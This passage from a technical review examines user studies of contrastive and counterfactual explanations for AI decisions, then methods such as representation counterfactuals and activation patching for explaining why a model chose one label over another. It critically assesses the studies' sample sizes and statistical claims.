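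The results for trust were different. People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive answers than with full answers, but neither type of answer differed significantly from no explanation. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive answers, between 3.0 and 3.2 for both with full answers, and 3.33 and 3.5 with no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw full answers were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw no explanation.

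So the contrastive answers may have prevented a loss of trust rather than increased it. Winikoff speculates that long or complicated explanations put people off. The systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so the study can't show whether contrastive answers would also make people trust a system that made mistakes.

The evidence that contrastive answers improve understanding is weak. Participants rated their own understanding, and contrastive answers did better in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.04). If the explanations made no difference, six independent tests at the 5% level would still have about a 26% chance of producing at least one such result. Participants also rated the two kinds of answer about the same for quality and level of detail.

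An earlier driving study, *Towards Accountability* by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, also had mixed results. It tested several types of explanation for a self-driving car's behaviour on 101 people. Winikoff reports that people who saw contrastive explanations understood the car's behaviour no better than people who saw ordinary "why" explanations, but were better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. He also cites the study as evidence that contrastive explanations are the most effective kind, but one advantage and one null result don't support so strong a conclusion.

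### Contrast or brevity

Contrastive explanations usually give fewer reasons, so people might benefit from the shorter list rather than from the contrast. Buçinca and colleagues expected contrastive explanations to help both because they address what the user doesn't know and because they are shorter and easier to read.

Contrast and brevity are hard to separate because leaving out shared causes shortens an explanation. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) found that people explaining job labels tended to mark fewer words in a biography as relevant when the question named an alternative, such as why someone was a dentist rather than a surgeon. The study also compared contrastive and ordinary methods for finding the words that mattered to a model. With only two possible labels, the methods gave the same results, as expected, because evidence for one label is then also evidence against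 the other. The job data had more than two labels, including several medical occupations, but the contrastive methods still matched the human choices no better than the ordinary ones.

Winikoff's study can't separate the effect of contrast from the effect of length, because every contrastive answer was also shorter. Four of the six contrastive answers didn't state the foil, so readers saw only a short explanation. But people preferred the full answers about the spatula and the charging station, which suggests they weren't just choosing the answer with fewer reasons.

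In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) analysed how 698 people ranked six types of explanation. Each person read about one of six decisions, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. Overall, people ranked complete explanations highest for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness, trust and general preference, but contrastive explanations did about as well in some situations. For a late arrival, people liked a comparison with their usual journey, and for a refused loan, they preferred a comparison with a successful applicant to the complete explanation.

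People who liked the contrastive explanations often praised them for being clear and brief. But the explanation that came last on every measure was also brief, and it compared the person with someone who had received the *same* decision. The contrastive explanation that used another person was just as selective, but compared them with someone who had received the opposite decision. This suggests that the choice of comparison matters as well as the length. Ahn and Alikhani asked for rankings and did not test what anyone had learned, so their results only show what people like.

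In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on learning, the explanations with random foils came closest to a control, because they used the same format as those with predicted foils and also described two exercises. People learned only slightly more from random foils than from unilateral explanations (41% compared with 39%), and they learned more from predicted foils (47%). If these estimates are right, most of the gain came from choosing a better foil. But the difference between predicted and random foils is uncertain. Detecting an effect of 0.26 reliably would take roughly 230 people in each group, and the experiment had about 135.

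The contrastive explanations in that experiment may not have been shorter than the unilateral ones. In the published example about Natalie, each has about 70 words. The contrastive one gives fewer reasons for choosing pilates but explains them at greater length, and it also describes resistance training. Learning about a second exercise could itself help readers on a test about exercises, whether or not they had been thinking of that exercise.

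A better test would keep the number of words and reasons the same across groups. One group would see reasons that separate the fact from each participant's own foil, with the foil named. A second would see the same reasons without the foil named, and a third would see equally many true reasons that apply to both fact and foil. If the third group did as well as the first, brevity would be enough. Comparing the first two groups would show whether people need to be told the foil.

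## User studies of explanations that show a changed input

By 2021, researchers had published at least 100 methods for finding counterfactual explanations but had rarely tested them on people. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 117 papers and found user studies in only 36. Many of these studies compared giving people counterfactuals with giving them no explanation, and did not test a particular method. Researchers tested the method they were proposing in only 25 papers and compared it with another method in only 7.

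Keane and colleagues complained that designers were relying on intuition about what makes a good counterfactual. For example, most designers wanted explanations to change as few features as possible. But when a group at the University of Ulm varied the number of changed features, people rated explanations with two or three changes higher than those with one.

Since then, researchers have compared different kinds of changed input with each other and with other explanations. In the experiments below, participants did not choose the foil, and there were often only two possible outcomes. The results are therefore evidence about the input contrast, not about whether the explanations answered participants' own questions.

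### Feeling informed and predicting the model

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do with a new input. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) measured this ability separately from how well people thought they understood. They asked 45 people to imagine having diabetes and using a system that advised them to take more or less insulin than usual.

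One group saw rules, such as the temperature above which the advice would have been different. Another saw two similar past situations, one where the system's advice had been right and one where the opposite advice had been right. A third group saw no explanation. The researchers expected rules to work better because a rule gives the point where the advice changes, while people who see two examples have to guess where between them it changes.

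After 18 practice cases, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new cases and said which of three factors had decided it. Rules made people better at identifying the factor and, compared with no explanation, made them think they understood the system better. But neither rules nor examples significantly improved predictions of the advice.

How well people thought they understood the system was almost unrelated to how well they predicted it (r = −0.007). With 45 people, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.3, so there could be a weak relationship. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their exercise experiment, where people who felt more competent had not learned more. The lack of improvement in predictions is less certain, because a comparison between groups of 15 can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

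In a second experiment, with 45 other people, the system was right two-thirds of the time. Both kinds of explanation made people follow the system's advice more often, even when it was wrong, and neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones. They showed 127 people an app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. A second group read the matching causal explanations, in this case that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. A third group learned only that he was over the limit.

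Participants predicted the app's answer for 40 people, seeing the right answer and an explanation after each prediction. They then made predictions for 40 more people without feedback. The table shows their accuracy over both parts and their satisfaction and trust scores out of 40.

| What people saw | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
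| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Answer only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People predicted the app's behavior significantly better with counterfactuals than with the answer alone, but the gain was less than two questions in 40. The group given causal explanations did not differ significantly from either of the other groups in prediction, although people found counterfactuals significantly more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations.

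The causal explanations may have been a weak comparison, because they only repeated a number that participants could already see, whereas the counterfactuals added a second number on the other side of the limit. Warren and colleagues suggest that this is why people rated the causal explanations so low. Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the answer alone on satisfaction or trust.

The experiment also compared *categorical* features, which have a few separate values, with *continuous* ones, which vary along a scale. People predicted the app's answers more accurately when instructed to consider gender or whether the drinker had a full stomach than when instructed to consider weight or how long the person had been drinking. They improved between the first and second parts only on the categorical features.

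Most methods for finding counterfactuals don't take this difference into account. However, the pattern didn't differ significantly between types of explanation, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals work especially well for categorical features. Warren and colleagues think the number of values may matter more than the type of feature. Their materials contained 60 different drinking times and 36 weights, but only two genders.

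### Close, realistic or covering a range

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) expected people to learn more from realistic changed inputs than from those closest to the original input, and tested this with a game.

In an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues, players ran a zoo for aliens and decided how many leaves of each of five plants to feed them. A good mixture made the number of aliens grow, and a bad one made it shrink. Growth depended on how much of plant 2 the aliens got, but only if they also got one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Players didn't know this rule. After every second round, they saw what would have worked better than their last two choices. One group saw the closest better mixture, while the other saw better mixtures from the model's training data, which the researchers counted as plausible.

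The researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and analysed the results of 74. Contrary to their prediction, people who saw the closest mixtures ended up with more aliens. The difference was significant in the last two of the 12 rounds, with effect sizes of 0.69 and 1.10. Each round multiplies the previous number of aliens, so the final totals reflect earlier choices as well as what people knew by the end.

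The closest counterfactuals helped people choose better, but the groups rated the explanations as about equally helpful, with averages of 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5. They were also about equally good at saying which plants mattered.

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), an earlier paper by the same team, supports the idea that players learn from the explanations and not just from practice. Kuhl and colleagues compared players who saw counterfactuals with players who saw no explanation, and report that the counterfactuals helped. In the first experiment, players without explanations learned so little that the researchers ran a second experiment with a simpler version of the game.

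Kuhl and colleagues offer several reasons why the closest mixtures worked better. These mixtures may have been easier to compare with the player's own choice, or players may have tried harder after seeing that they had only just missed.

The game was an unusually favourable setting for the closest counterfactuals, though. Players could feed the aliens any combination of leaves, so no suggestion was impossible. They also didn't know what aliens normally eat, so they couldn't tell whether a mixture was realistic.

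Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether people benefit more from a range of changed inputs than from a single one. The loan example shows why they might. The bank approved anyone whose score, 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt − 1, was 0 or more. A single changed input (a point counterfactual) could be an income of 50 with debts of 20, which scores 0. The applicant can't tell from this alone whether an income of 48 with debts of 15 would also be enough.

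An *interval counterfactual* could be any income from 45 to 55 with any debts from 6 to 16. The least favourable combination in this range is an income of 45 with debts of 16, which scores 0. Every other combination scores higher, so the applicant knows that an income of 48 with debts of 15 would be enough, and that she can miss a target slightly and still get the loan.

However, the range doesn't show the whole boundary between refusal and approval. In this example, it touches the boundary only at the least favourable combination. The applicant might also wrongly conclude that the bank would refuse an income of 50 with debts of 20, because that combination lies outside the range.

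Röber and colleagues recruited 236 people through Mechanical Turk to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of an AI. Some people saw no explanation. The others saw either scores for how much each feature had contributed to the AI's price, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The counterfactuals showed what would have made the AI's price 50,000 lower.

In the first 20 trials, people saw the AI's price and the explanation, then estimated the true price. The table shows the difference between their errors and those of people who saw no explanation, in standard deviations and adjusted for gender, education and age. Negative numbers mean that people who saw the explanation made smaller errors.

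| Explanation | Difference in error | p |
|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Point counterfactual | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.16 | Below 0.05 |

Only interval counterfactuals were significantly better than no explanation. They beat point counterfactuals by just 0.04 standard deviations, and none of the three types of explanation differed significantly from another. Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are superior to the other explanations therefore goes beyond their results.

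Röber and colleagues treat smaller errors on this task as a sign of better understanding. But people could see the AI's price, so they could have reduced their errors just by staying closer to it. The next 20 trials tested understanding more directly, because people had to predict the AI's price without seeing it or an explanation. No group did significantly better than the others. If the ranges had taught people where the AI's price changes, the ranges should have improved these predictions.

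The last 30 trials measured *demonstrated trust*, meaning how often people relied on the AI, not how much they said they trusted it. For each house, participants chose whether to use their own estimate or the AI's, and more accurate choices gave them a better chance of winning a gift card. People who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation, while the other two groups did not. Seeing intervals multiplied the odds of choosing the AI by an estimated factor of about 54. This estimate compares people with the same underlying tendency to use the AI, so the difference between the groups' averages could be much smaller.

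The effect was no longer significant when the researchers hid three of the ten features. People generally made smaller errors when they followed the AI, so relying on it was often sensible. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so their results can't show whether intervals would also make people rely on an inaccurate one. Van der Waa and colleagues' second experiment suggests this is a risk.

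### Which changes people would choose

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) studied which counterfactuals people prefer as advice. In a pilot with 20 scenarios, 20 people imagined that a bank had refused them a loan and chose between two ways of getting it.

One option was closer to the original application on a standard distance measure, which divides each change by the feature's range and adds up the results. The other was closer on a measure that gave more weight to changes the researchers thought would be harder. People chose the first option in 63.81% of cases.

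Choudhury and colleagues take this as evidence that the standard measure is a poor guide to what people want. But they used only pairs of options on which the two measures disagreed, so we can't infer from the figure how often the standard measure would predict people's choices in general. The figure does show that the researchers' own weights did worse. Participants disagreed widely about which changes were hard. One, for example, would rather have moved from a private-sector job to a government one than asked for a smaller loan.

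The main study therefore gave each person their own weights. In the first of two interviews, 41 people made 25 choices between pairs of counterfactuals. The researchers used these to fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature *i* a strength β*ᵢ*. The probability that someone would rather change feature *i* than feature *j* is

1/(1 + e^(−(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*)))

The feature's weight is then −β*ᵢ*, so changes that a person tends to avoid count for more. This probability depends only on the differences between strengths, so the researchers have to decide where to put zero. That choice can change which counterfactual has the smallest weighted distance.

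In the second interview, people chose between an option that was closer on the standard measure and one that was closer according to their own weights. They chose the option that was closer by their own weights in 80.2% of cases.

The interviewer also looked for limits on what people would accept. If someone was willing to raise their monthly income from $5,000 to $5,500, the interviewer increased the target to $6,000, then $6,500, until the person switched to the other option or rejected both. One participant wouldn't consider a rise of more than 20% because it would mean changing jobs. People chose round numbers over exact ones about half the time, so rounding made no difference.

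Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in a model that predicts a person's choice in two stages:

1. Discard any counterfactual that changes a feature by more than the person would accept.
2. Of those that remain, choose the one with the smallest distance according to the person's own weights.

Suppose our loan applicant could earn £20,000 more, owe £16,000 less, or earn £10,000 more and owe £8,000 less. She finds paying off £1,000 twice as hard as earning another £1,000, and she can't increase her income by more than £15,000. If income and debt have equal ranges, her weights give the three options difficulty scores of 20, 32 and 26. The income change has the lowest score, but it exceeds her limit, so the model predicts that she will choose the combined change.

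The model predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy, but on only 32 scenarios (27 correct). Choudhury and colleagues had started with 369 scenarios and kept those where both options were within the person's limits, so the result tests the weights but not the first stage of the model. Even if the 32 choices were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 68% to 93%. They also built the model using data from the same study, and they acknowledge that it needs testing on new people.

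A bank might not need to estimate the limits, because applicants could state them when they ask for an explanation. The search could then exclude suggestions applicants would reject, but this could hide a reason for the original refusal.

### When people prefer to hear the cause

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, studied buildings where automatic rules control lights, doors and other devices. They showed 17 people six scenes at home or at work in which a device did something unexpected. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation.

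People had no clear overall preference between causal and counterfactual explanations. They ranked causal explanations first slightly more often, but also last more often. They preferred causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the device was doing and the explanation suggested an action they could take. They found causal explanations much easier to read, rating their language 4.24 out of 5, compared with 2.94 for counterfactuals. They rated the usefulness of the content about equally, at 3.53 for causal explanations and 3.65 for counterfactuals.

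Causal and counterfactual explanations could amount to the same thing when nobody was able to change the relevant conditions. For example, the causal explanation for a locked meeting room was that it was before 8:30 in the morning, and the counterfactual was that the door would be open if it were not before 8:30. The rule has a single condition, so the counterfactual only reverses the cause. The user can only wait, which they could work out from the causal explanation.

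The explanations differed more when a counterfactual involved another rule. In one scene, the lights were at 70% because only one person was in the room. The counterfactual was that they would have been at 100% if someone had connected a device to the projector. From this, the user could learn how to get brighter lights, but not why they were at 70%.

These preferences are tentative because the study had only 17 participants, all personal contacts of the researchers. The quality of the explanations also varied between scenes. In the scene where a speaker stayed off, the causal explanation was that the system had not executed any rule, while the counterfactual mentioned the meeting that was keeping the speaker off. Participants who preferred the counterfactual in that scene may have done so only because it mentioned the meeting.

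## Changing the model's representation instead of its input

These studies mostly changed numerical and categorical inputs, such as units of alcohol or leaves of a plant. A search can raise an income slightly and check whether the score improves, but it can't change a word slightly. Text is *discrete*, meaning no word is one-hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". However, a language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*, and a search can change those numbers by any amount.

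Some attributes of a text are also hard to change on their own. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved et al., 2021) discusses a classifier that judges whether a news article is positive or negative. Someone might ask whether the politician in the article affected the result. Swapping the name is easy, but the choice of politician also affects the topics, the adjectives and the other people mentioned. A program could probably still tell whom the article was about without the name. The right comparison would be the same article about someone else, but it isn't clear what that article would contain.

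Researchers get around these problems in two ways. Some search among the numbers inside a model and turn the result back into an input, which gives an ordinary counterfactual explanation. Others change the classifier's activations and run the rest of the classifier on them, without producing a new input. The changed activations are a *representation counterfactual*.

### Searching inside the model and returning with a text

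Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, take the first route. Their method works in four steps:

1. Adjust the embeddings so that the classifier moves towards the other label, with a penalty for every change. This is much like Wachter and colleagues' search.
2. After each of 30 adjustments, use a language model built on the classifier to suggest a replacement word for each position.
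3. Estimate how much each suggested word helps, on average, in combination with others.
4. Try combinations of the best words, changing at most 15% of the tokens, until the classifier gives the other label.

With one classifier of short film reviews, the method failed on 4.2% of reviews and, when it succeeded, changed an average of 3.1% of the tokens. Without the first step, it failed on 7.3%, but the text was more natural on a standard measure. Pope and Fern explain that the search can produce "unnatural" embeddings, unlike those of any text the language model has seen. This does limited harm here, because the method ends with real tokens and checks the label the classifier gives them.

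The new texts often differed from the originals in only one or two emotional words, while the rest of the review still supported the original label. This suggests that the classifier relied on only a few words in each review.

A similar approach can help avoid the almost invisible changes that fool image classifiers. An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. Searching among those numbers instead of pixels favours changes that people can see, though it finds only pictures that the generator can produce.

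### The part of the state that separates fact from foil

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, work with the classifier's own activations. They use the fact that the last step of most neural classifiers is simple. The network has turned the input into a final activation, **h**, and each label has its own list of weights, **w**. To get a label's logit, the network multiplies each number in **h** by the matching weight and adds up the results, which we can write as **w** · **h**. The logit difference between fact and foil is then

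**w**_P · **h** − **w**_Q · **h** = (**w**_P − **w**_Q) · **h** = **u** · **h**

where **u** is the difference between the two lists of weights. We can split **h** into a part that points along **u** and a part at right angles to it. The second part adds the same amount to both logits, so it can't favour either label. The part along **u** is the *contrastive projection*:

C(**h**) = (**u** · **h** / **u** · **u**) **u**

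Suppose the final activation is (1, 3) and the labels P, Q and R have weights (2, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Their logits are 5, 4 and −1, so the model predicts P.

| Foil | **u** | Logit difference | Projection | Logits of P, Q and R after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 2, 1, 2 |
| R | (0, 2) | 6 | (0, 3) | 3, 3, −3 |

The first number makes the model rank P above Q, and the second makes it rank P above R. The second number adds 3 to the logits of both P and Q, so under Lipton's difference condition it does not belong in an answer to "Why P rather than Q?"

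The projection preserves the difference between the two logits but not the logits themselves. It can also change the logits of other labels. After the projection for P and Q, the logit of R rises from −1 to 2 and equals that of P. The projected state is therefore suitable only for comparing the two labels that define it.

The geometry we used for the loan applicant also gives the smallest change that produces the foil here, as long as no third label ends up scoring higher than the foil. To get Q, we lower the first number from 1 to just below 0. To get R, we lower the second from 3 to just below 0.

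### What the contrast showed in two classifiers

The projection identifies which part of the final activation matters, but not which part of the input produced it. Jacovi and colleagues therefore remove something from the input or the activation and measure how the model's preference changes. They measure this preference as the probability of the fact given that the answer is either the fact or the foil. As with Hitchcock's reading of contrastive questions, this probability depends only on the logit difference, so it is the same with or without the projection. An experimenter who already records the logit difference does not need to project first.

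Jacovi and colleagues studied a model that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Such models tend to answer "entailment" when all the main words of the second sentence also appear in the first. When the researchers removed information about this overlap from the final activation, the model's preference for "entailment" over "neutral" fell by 43 percentage points, but its preference for "entailment" over "contradiction" fell by less than one. So word overlap helps explain why the model chose "entailment" over "neutral", but not why it chose "entailment" over "contradiction".

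Another model guessed people's professions from short biographies. The researchers removed information about gender from the model's representation. This had the largest effect on the model's preference for "paralegal" over "attorney", which changed by 80 percentage points. In this dataset, 91% of the paralegals and 38% of the attorneys are women. When the researchers instead hid names and pronouns in the text, this preference fell by only 10.5 points on average.

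The gap between 80 and 10.5 has at least two possible explanations. Biographies still contain clues to gender after the names and pronouns are removed. Removing gender from an activation may also remove other information correlated with it. Jacovi and colleagues used a method that trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, deletes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats this until no linear classifier can detect the concept. When Feder and colleagues tested the same method against real changes to texts, it greatly overestimated the effects of gender and race.

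### Removing a concept or changing its value

Feder and colleagues try to avoid this by training the model to forget one concept while keeping a related one. They continue training a language model on its usual tasks and add two more. The model must get worse at a task that needs the first concept and better at a task that needs the second. For the political article, it might have to forget the adjectives but still recognise the politician.

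They then compare a classifier's predictions when it uses the original language model and when it uses the altered one. In a test on product and film reviews, they measured the true effect of adjectives by deleting them. This changed the predicted probabilities by 0.397 on average, and their method estimated 0.385. When they selected the data so that positive reviews contained more adjectives, the true effect rose to 0.634 and the estimate to 0.603. Comparing predictions for texts with and without the concept gave estimates of 0.01 and 0.126, respectively.

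These estimates are very close, but they compare two classifiers, each trained on its own version of the language model. They show what the prediction would be if the system had learned without the concept, whereas a user who asks why the existing classifier answered P rather than Q wants to know how that classifier used the concept.

Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, change the value of a concept, such as gender, in a text's representation without changing the classifier. They first find the directions in the activation that carry linear information about the concept. They keep the part of the activation orthogonal to those directions and replace the rest with the values they would expect in a text with the new concept value, given the part they kept.

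In a simplified case, the activation has two numbers and only the second carries information about gender. Suppose the second number is typically half the first, plus 1, in texts about women, and half the first, minus 1, in texts about men. If a text about a man has the activation (2, −0.3), its counterfactual is (2, 2). The first number stays the same, and the second becomes half of 2, plus 1, which is the typical value in texts about women with the same first number.

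Lemberger and Saillenfest checked these states against real edits. They generated short texts about people's moods from templates and changed a person's gender or race by swapping the name and any pronouns. The classifier predicted the mood. In half of the tests, gender or race was unrelated to mood in the training data. In the other half, they linked the two, for example by making 80% of the joyful people women and 80% of the people in other moods men.

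The table shows the share of texts where the classifier gave the altered state and the edited text the same label. It also shows how far apart the classifier's predicted probabilities for the two were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attribute and training data | Same label | Distance, altered state | Distance, original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, unrelated to mood | 82.7% | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| Race, unrelated to mood | 82.9% | 0.161 | 0.161 |
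| Gender, linked to mood | 71.8% | 0.237 | 0.225 |
| Race, linked to mood | 73.9% | 0.228 | 0.192 |

The 83% agreement is less impressive when we compare the last two columns. On average, the altered states were no closer to the edited texts than the *unaltered* ones were, and in the linked data they were further away. On this measure, leaving the activation unchanged would have predicted the effect of the edit at least as well.

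The edits may account for part of the difference between the two methods. Changing Heidi to Hugh changes the gender, but the particular name may also affect the classifier's prediction. When gender was unrelated to mood, the edits changed the prediction by 0.159 and the altered states changed it by only 0.013. The smaller figure could be the better estimate of the effect of gender alone. The effect of particular names doesn't explain why the altered states did worse when gender or race was linked to mood.

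Lemberger and Saillenfest also report a strong correlation between estimated and true effects for most individual texts in the linked data. But they calculated it after leaving out the texts on which the method did worst, which would tend to raise the correlation anyway.

The method did better at finding which professions a classifier confuses because of gender. Lemberger and Saillenfest changed the gender in the activation to female for men's biographies, then selected those that the classifier now correctly labelled "paralegal". Before the change, it had labelled a third of them "attorney". For that third, changing the gender produced the foil in "Why attorney rather than paralegal?" The method recovered eight of the ten most affected pairs of professions that earlier researchers had found by swapping gender words in the text.

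### Turning the altered state back into text

A changed activation is a list of numbers, and a user, or even a researcher, can't tell from it what has changed. *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) translates changed activations into text. It takes the activation for a biography, changes the gender it encodes, and passes it to an *inverter*, a language model trained to reconstruct the text that produced an activation. The inverter writes a first guess and revises it up to 20 times, each time computing the activation for its current text and comparing it with the target.

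Human readers mostly recognised the intended change. After it, they judged 86% of the men's biographies to be about women, up from 10%. For the women's biographies, the share they judged to be about men rose from 3% to 82%.

The new texts also differed in ways that swapping pronouns alone would not have produced. In biographies changed from male to female, "Ms" often replaced "Dr.", and words such as "maternal" and "domestic" became more common. In those changed from female to male, "developer" and "managers" became more common. In one biography, a male lawyer who worked on "a variety of different issues" became a woman who practised family law, among other things.

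These changes help us interpret the earlier experiments. If altering gender in an activation also removes a doctorate, a change in the predicted profession may be due to losing the doctorate. Avitan and colleagues interpret the changes as stereotypes in the model's representation. But they trained the inverter on biographies from the same collection, so the inverter may have added some of the stereotypes. They compared word frequencies with those in texts the inverter reconstructed from unaltered activations. This helps, but they acknowledge that it can't fully separate the two sources.

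Removing gender altogether raised the share of women's biographies that readers judged to be about men from 11% to 66%. Readers found the gender unclear in only 8%. An activation can lack information about gender, but a natural English biography usually reveals it, so the inverter had to produce text that indicated one gender or the other.

### Features that the model has learned

In all these methods, the researcher decides in advance which concept to change. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a set of features from the model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a combination of features, most of which are zero or near zero for any one input. A researcher then tries to work out what a feature represents by looking at which inputs activate it.

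*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) uses such features to edit image classifiers. In one example, a picture shows both a church and a golf ball, and the model labels it "church". Suppressing the main church feature changes the label to "golf ball", and so does strengthening the main golf ball feature. *SALVE* makes these changes permanently in the weights of the last layer. It multiplies each weight by a factor that depends only on which component of the activation the weight applies to, so multiplying the activation itself by the same factors would give the same logits. The edit therefore also describes a representation counterfactual.

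Suppressing the church feature reduced the model's accuracy on churches to almost zero, with little effect on other classes. The feature therefore gives strong control over the model's output, but it explains little because it nearly restates the label. Suppressing a feature for towers was more informative, because it made the model worse at recognising petrol pumps, some of which look like columns, but hardly affected churches.

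Flovik also measures how strongly one must suppress a feature before a label's logit, without its constant term, falls to zero. A contrastive question needs a different threshold, the point where the logits of fact and foil become equal. Suppose the fact, "church", has a logit of 6 and the foil, "golf ball", has a logit of 4. Each unit of suppression lowers the "church" logit by 3 and the "golf ball" logit by 0.5. The "church" logit reaches zero after 2 units, but the two logits become equal after (6 − 4)/(3 − 0.5) = 0.8 units.

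### Computed states and borrowed states

Activation patching differs from these methods mainly in that it copies the new activation from a single contrast run, whereas Lemberger and Saillenfest compute it from many texts.

If the earlier activation is (1, 3) and a contrast run gives (−1, 4), replacing only the first number gives (−1, 3). The logits of P and Q are now 1 and 2, so the model answers Q. This is *subspace patching*, in which the experimenter replaces only part of an activation with the same part from another run. The part can be a single number, as here, or any direction, such as the **u** of the contrastive projection.

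Lemberger and Saillenfest came close to comparing the two approaches in a test on restaurant reviews that people had edited to change one aspect, such as the food or the service. They tried to predict how each edit would affect a classifier's rating, using either a computed state or another real review with the right combination of opinions. Computed states gave better estimates of the size of the effect, with an error of 0.41 compared with 0.49 for borrowed reviews. Borrowed reviews were slightly better at predicting its direction, with an error of 0.83 compared with 0.87, but neither method did well, since random guessing had an error of 1.00.

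### States that no input would produce

Patching may put the model in a state that no real input produces, even though the borrowed activation comes from a real input. The state (−1, 3) takes its first number from one run and its second from another, and perhaps no input gives both. Computed states have the same problem. The model's response may then show what it *could* do in a state that never arises, rather than how it reached its answer.

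Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a form of this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A network with three internal numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, illustrates it. For an input *x*, the network sets *a* = *x*, *b* = 0 and *c* = *x*. The next layer ignores *a*, and the final output is 2*b* + *c*. The network therefore outputs *x*, and only *c* carries that information to the output.

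If the original input is 1 and the contrast input is 3, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Patching the direction that combines *a* and *b* equally sets *a* + *b* to 3, its value in the contrast run, and leaves *a* − *b* at 1. Then *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, exactly as in the contrast run. The patch produces this output because it uses the variation in *a*, which has no effect, to switch on *b*, which is always 0 in normal use. The matching output could lead an experimenter to conclude, wrongly, that the network uses this direction to tell the two inputs apart.

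One warning sign is that a larger patch has a smaller effect. Replacing both *a* and *b* with their values from the contrast run gives (3, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Another test is to drop the part of the direction that later layers ignore. Here that leaves *b*, which is 0 in both runs, so patching it does nothing. Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2, a small language model, on the task of completing sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk. They also give an example on the same task where subspace patching worked as intended, and they don't reject the method in general.

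Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree with this diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under the definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The small network supports part of each position. A direction isn't suspect merely because later layers ignore some of it. If we patch *a* and *c* together, we get (3, 0, 3), a state that the network produces in normal use, although *a* still has no effect. The other direction is a problem because it changes *b*, which never varies in normal use. This may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but it makes the direction a wrong explanation of why the model answered P rather than Q.

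A researcher could also use Avitan and colleagues' inverter to turn the patched activation into text, then run the model on that text and compare the new activation with the patched one. A very close match would show that some input produces nearly the patched state. Otherwise the result is less clear, because such an input may exist even if the inverter failed to find it.

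## Setting up a patching experiment for a stated foil

Even if the model could reach a patched state in normal use, the experiment may not test the contrast the user asked about. Suppose a language model continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France", and a user asks why it didn't write "Italy". The user has supplied one prompt and two outputs, but the experimenter still has to choose a second prompt, which activations to copy and in which direction, and how to measure the result.

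### The procedure

1. Write the fact and the foil as tokens, so that the model gives each of them a logit.
2. Choose a second prompt that the model continues with the foil.
3. Line up the two prompts, so that each token in one has a counterpart in the other.
4. Run the model on both prompts, save the activations, and record the logit difference in each run.
5. Copy one activation from one run into the other, let the computation continue, and record the new logit difference. Repeat this for other activations, one at a time.
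6. Express each result as a share of the gap between the two runs.

The first step is harder when answers are longer than one token. Someone might ask why a model gave the sum of 27 and 64 as 91 rather than 98. Some models treat "91" as one token, but others write it digit by digit. In those models, both answers start with the token "9", so the logit difference at the first token is always zero. The experimenter would have to add the "9" to the prompt and compare the logits for "1" and "8".

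For the question about Paris, a natural second prompt is "Rome is the capital of". In this invented example, France's logit minus Italy's is +4 in the Paris run and −3 in the Rome run, a gap of 7. The experimenter takes the activation at the token "Paris" in one of the middle layers and copies it to the same place in the Rome run. The logit difference rises from −3 to +2.6. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise such results with a formula that we can write as

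share restored = (patched − contrast) / (original − contrast)

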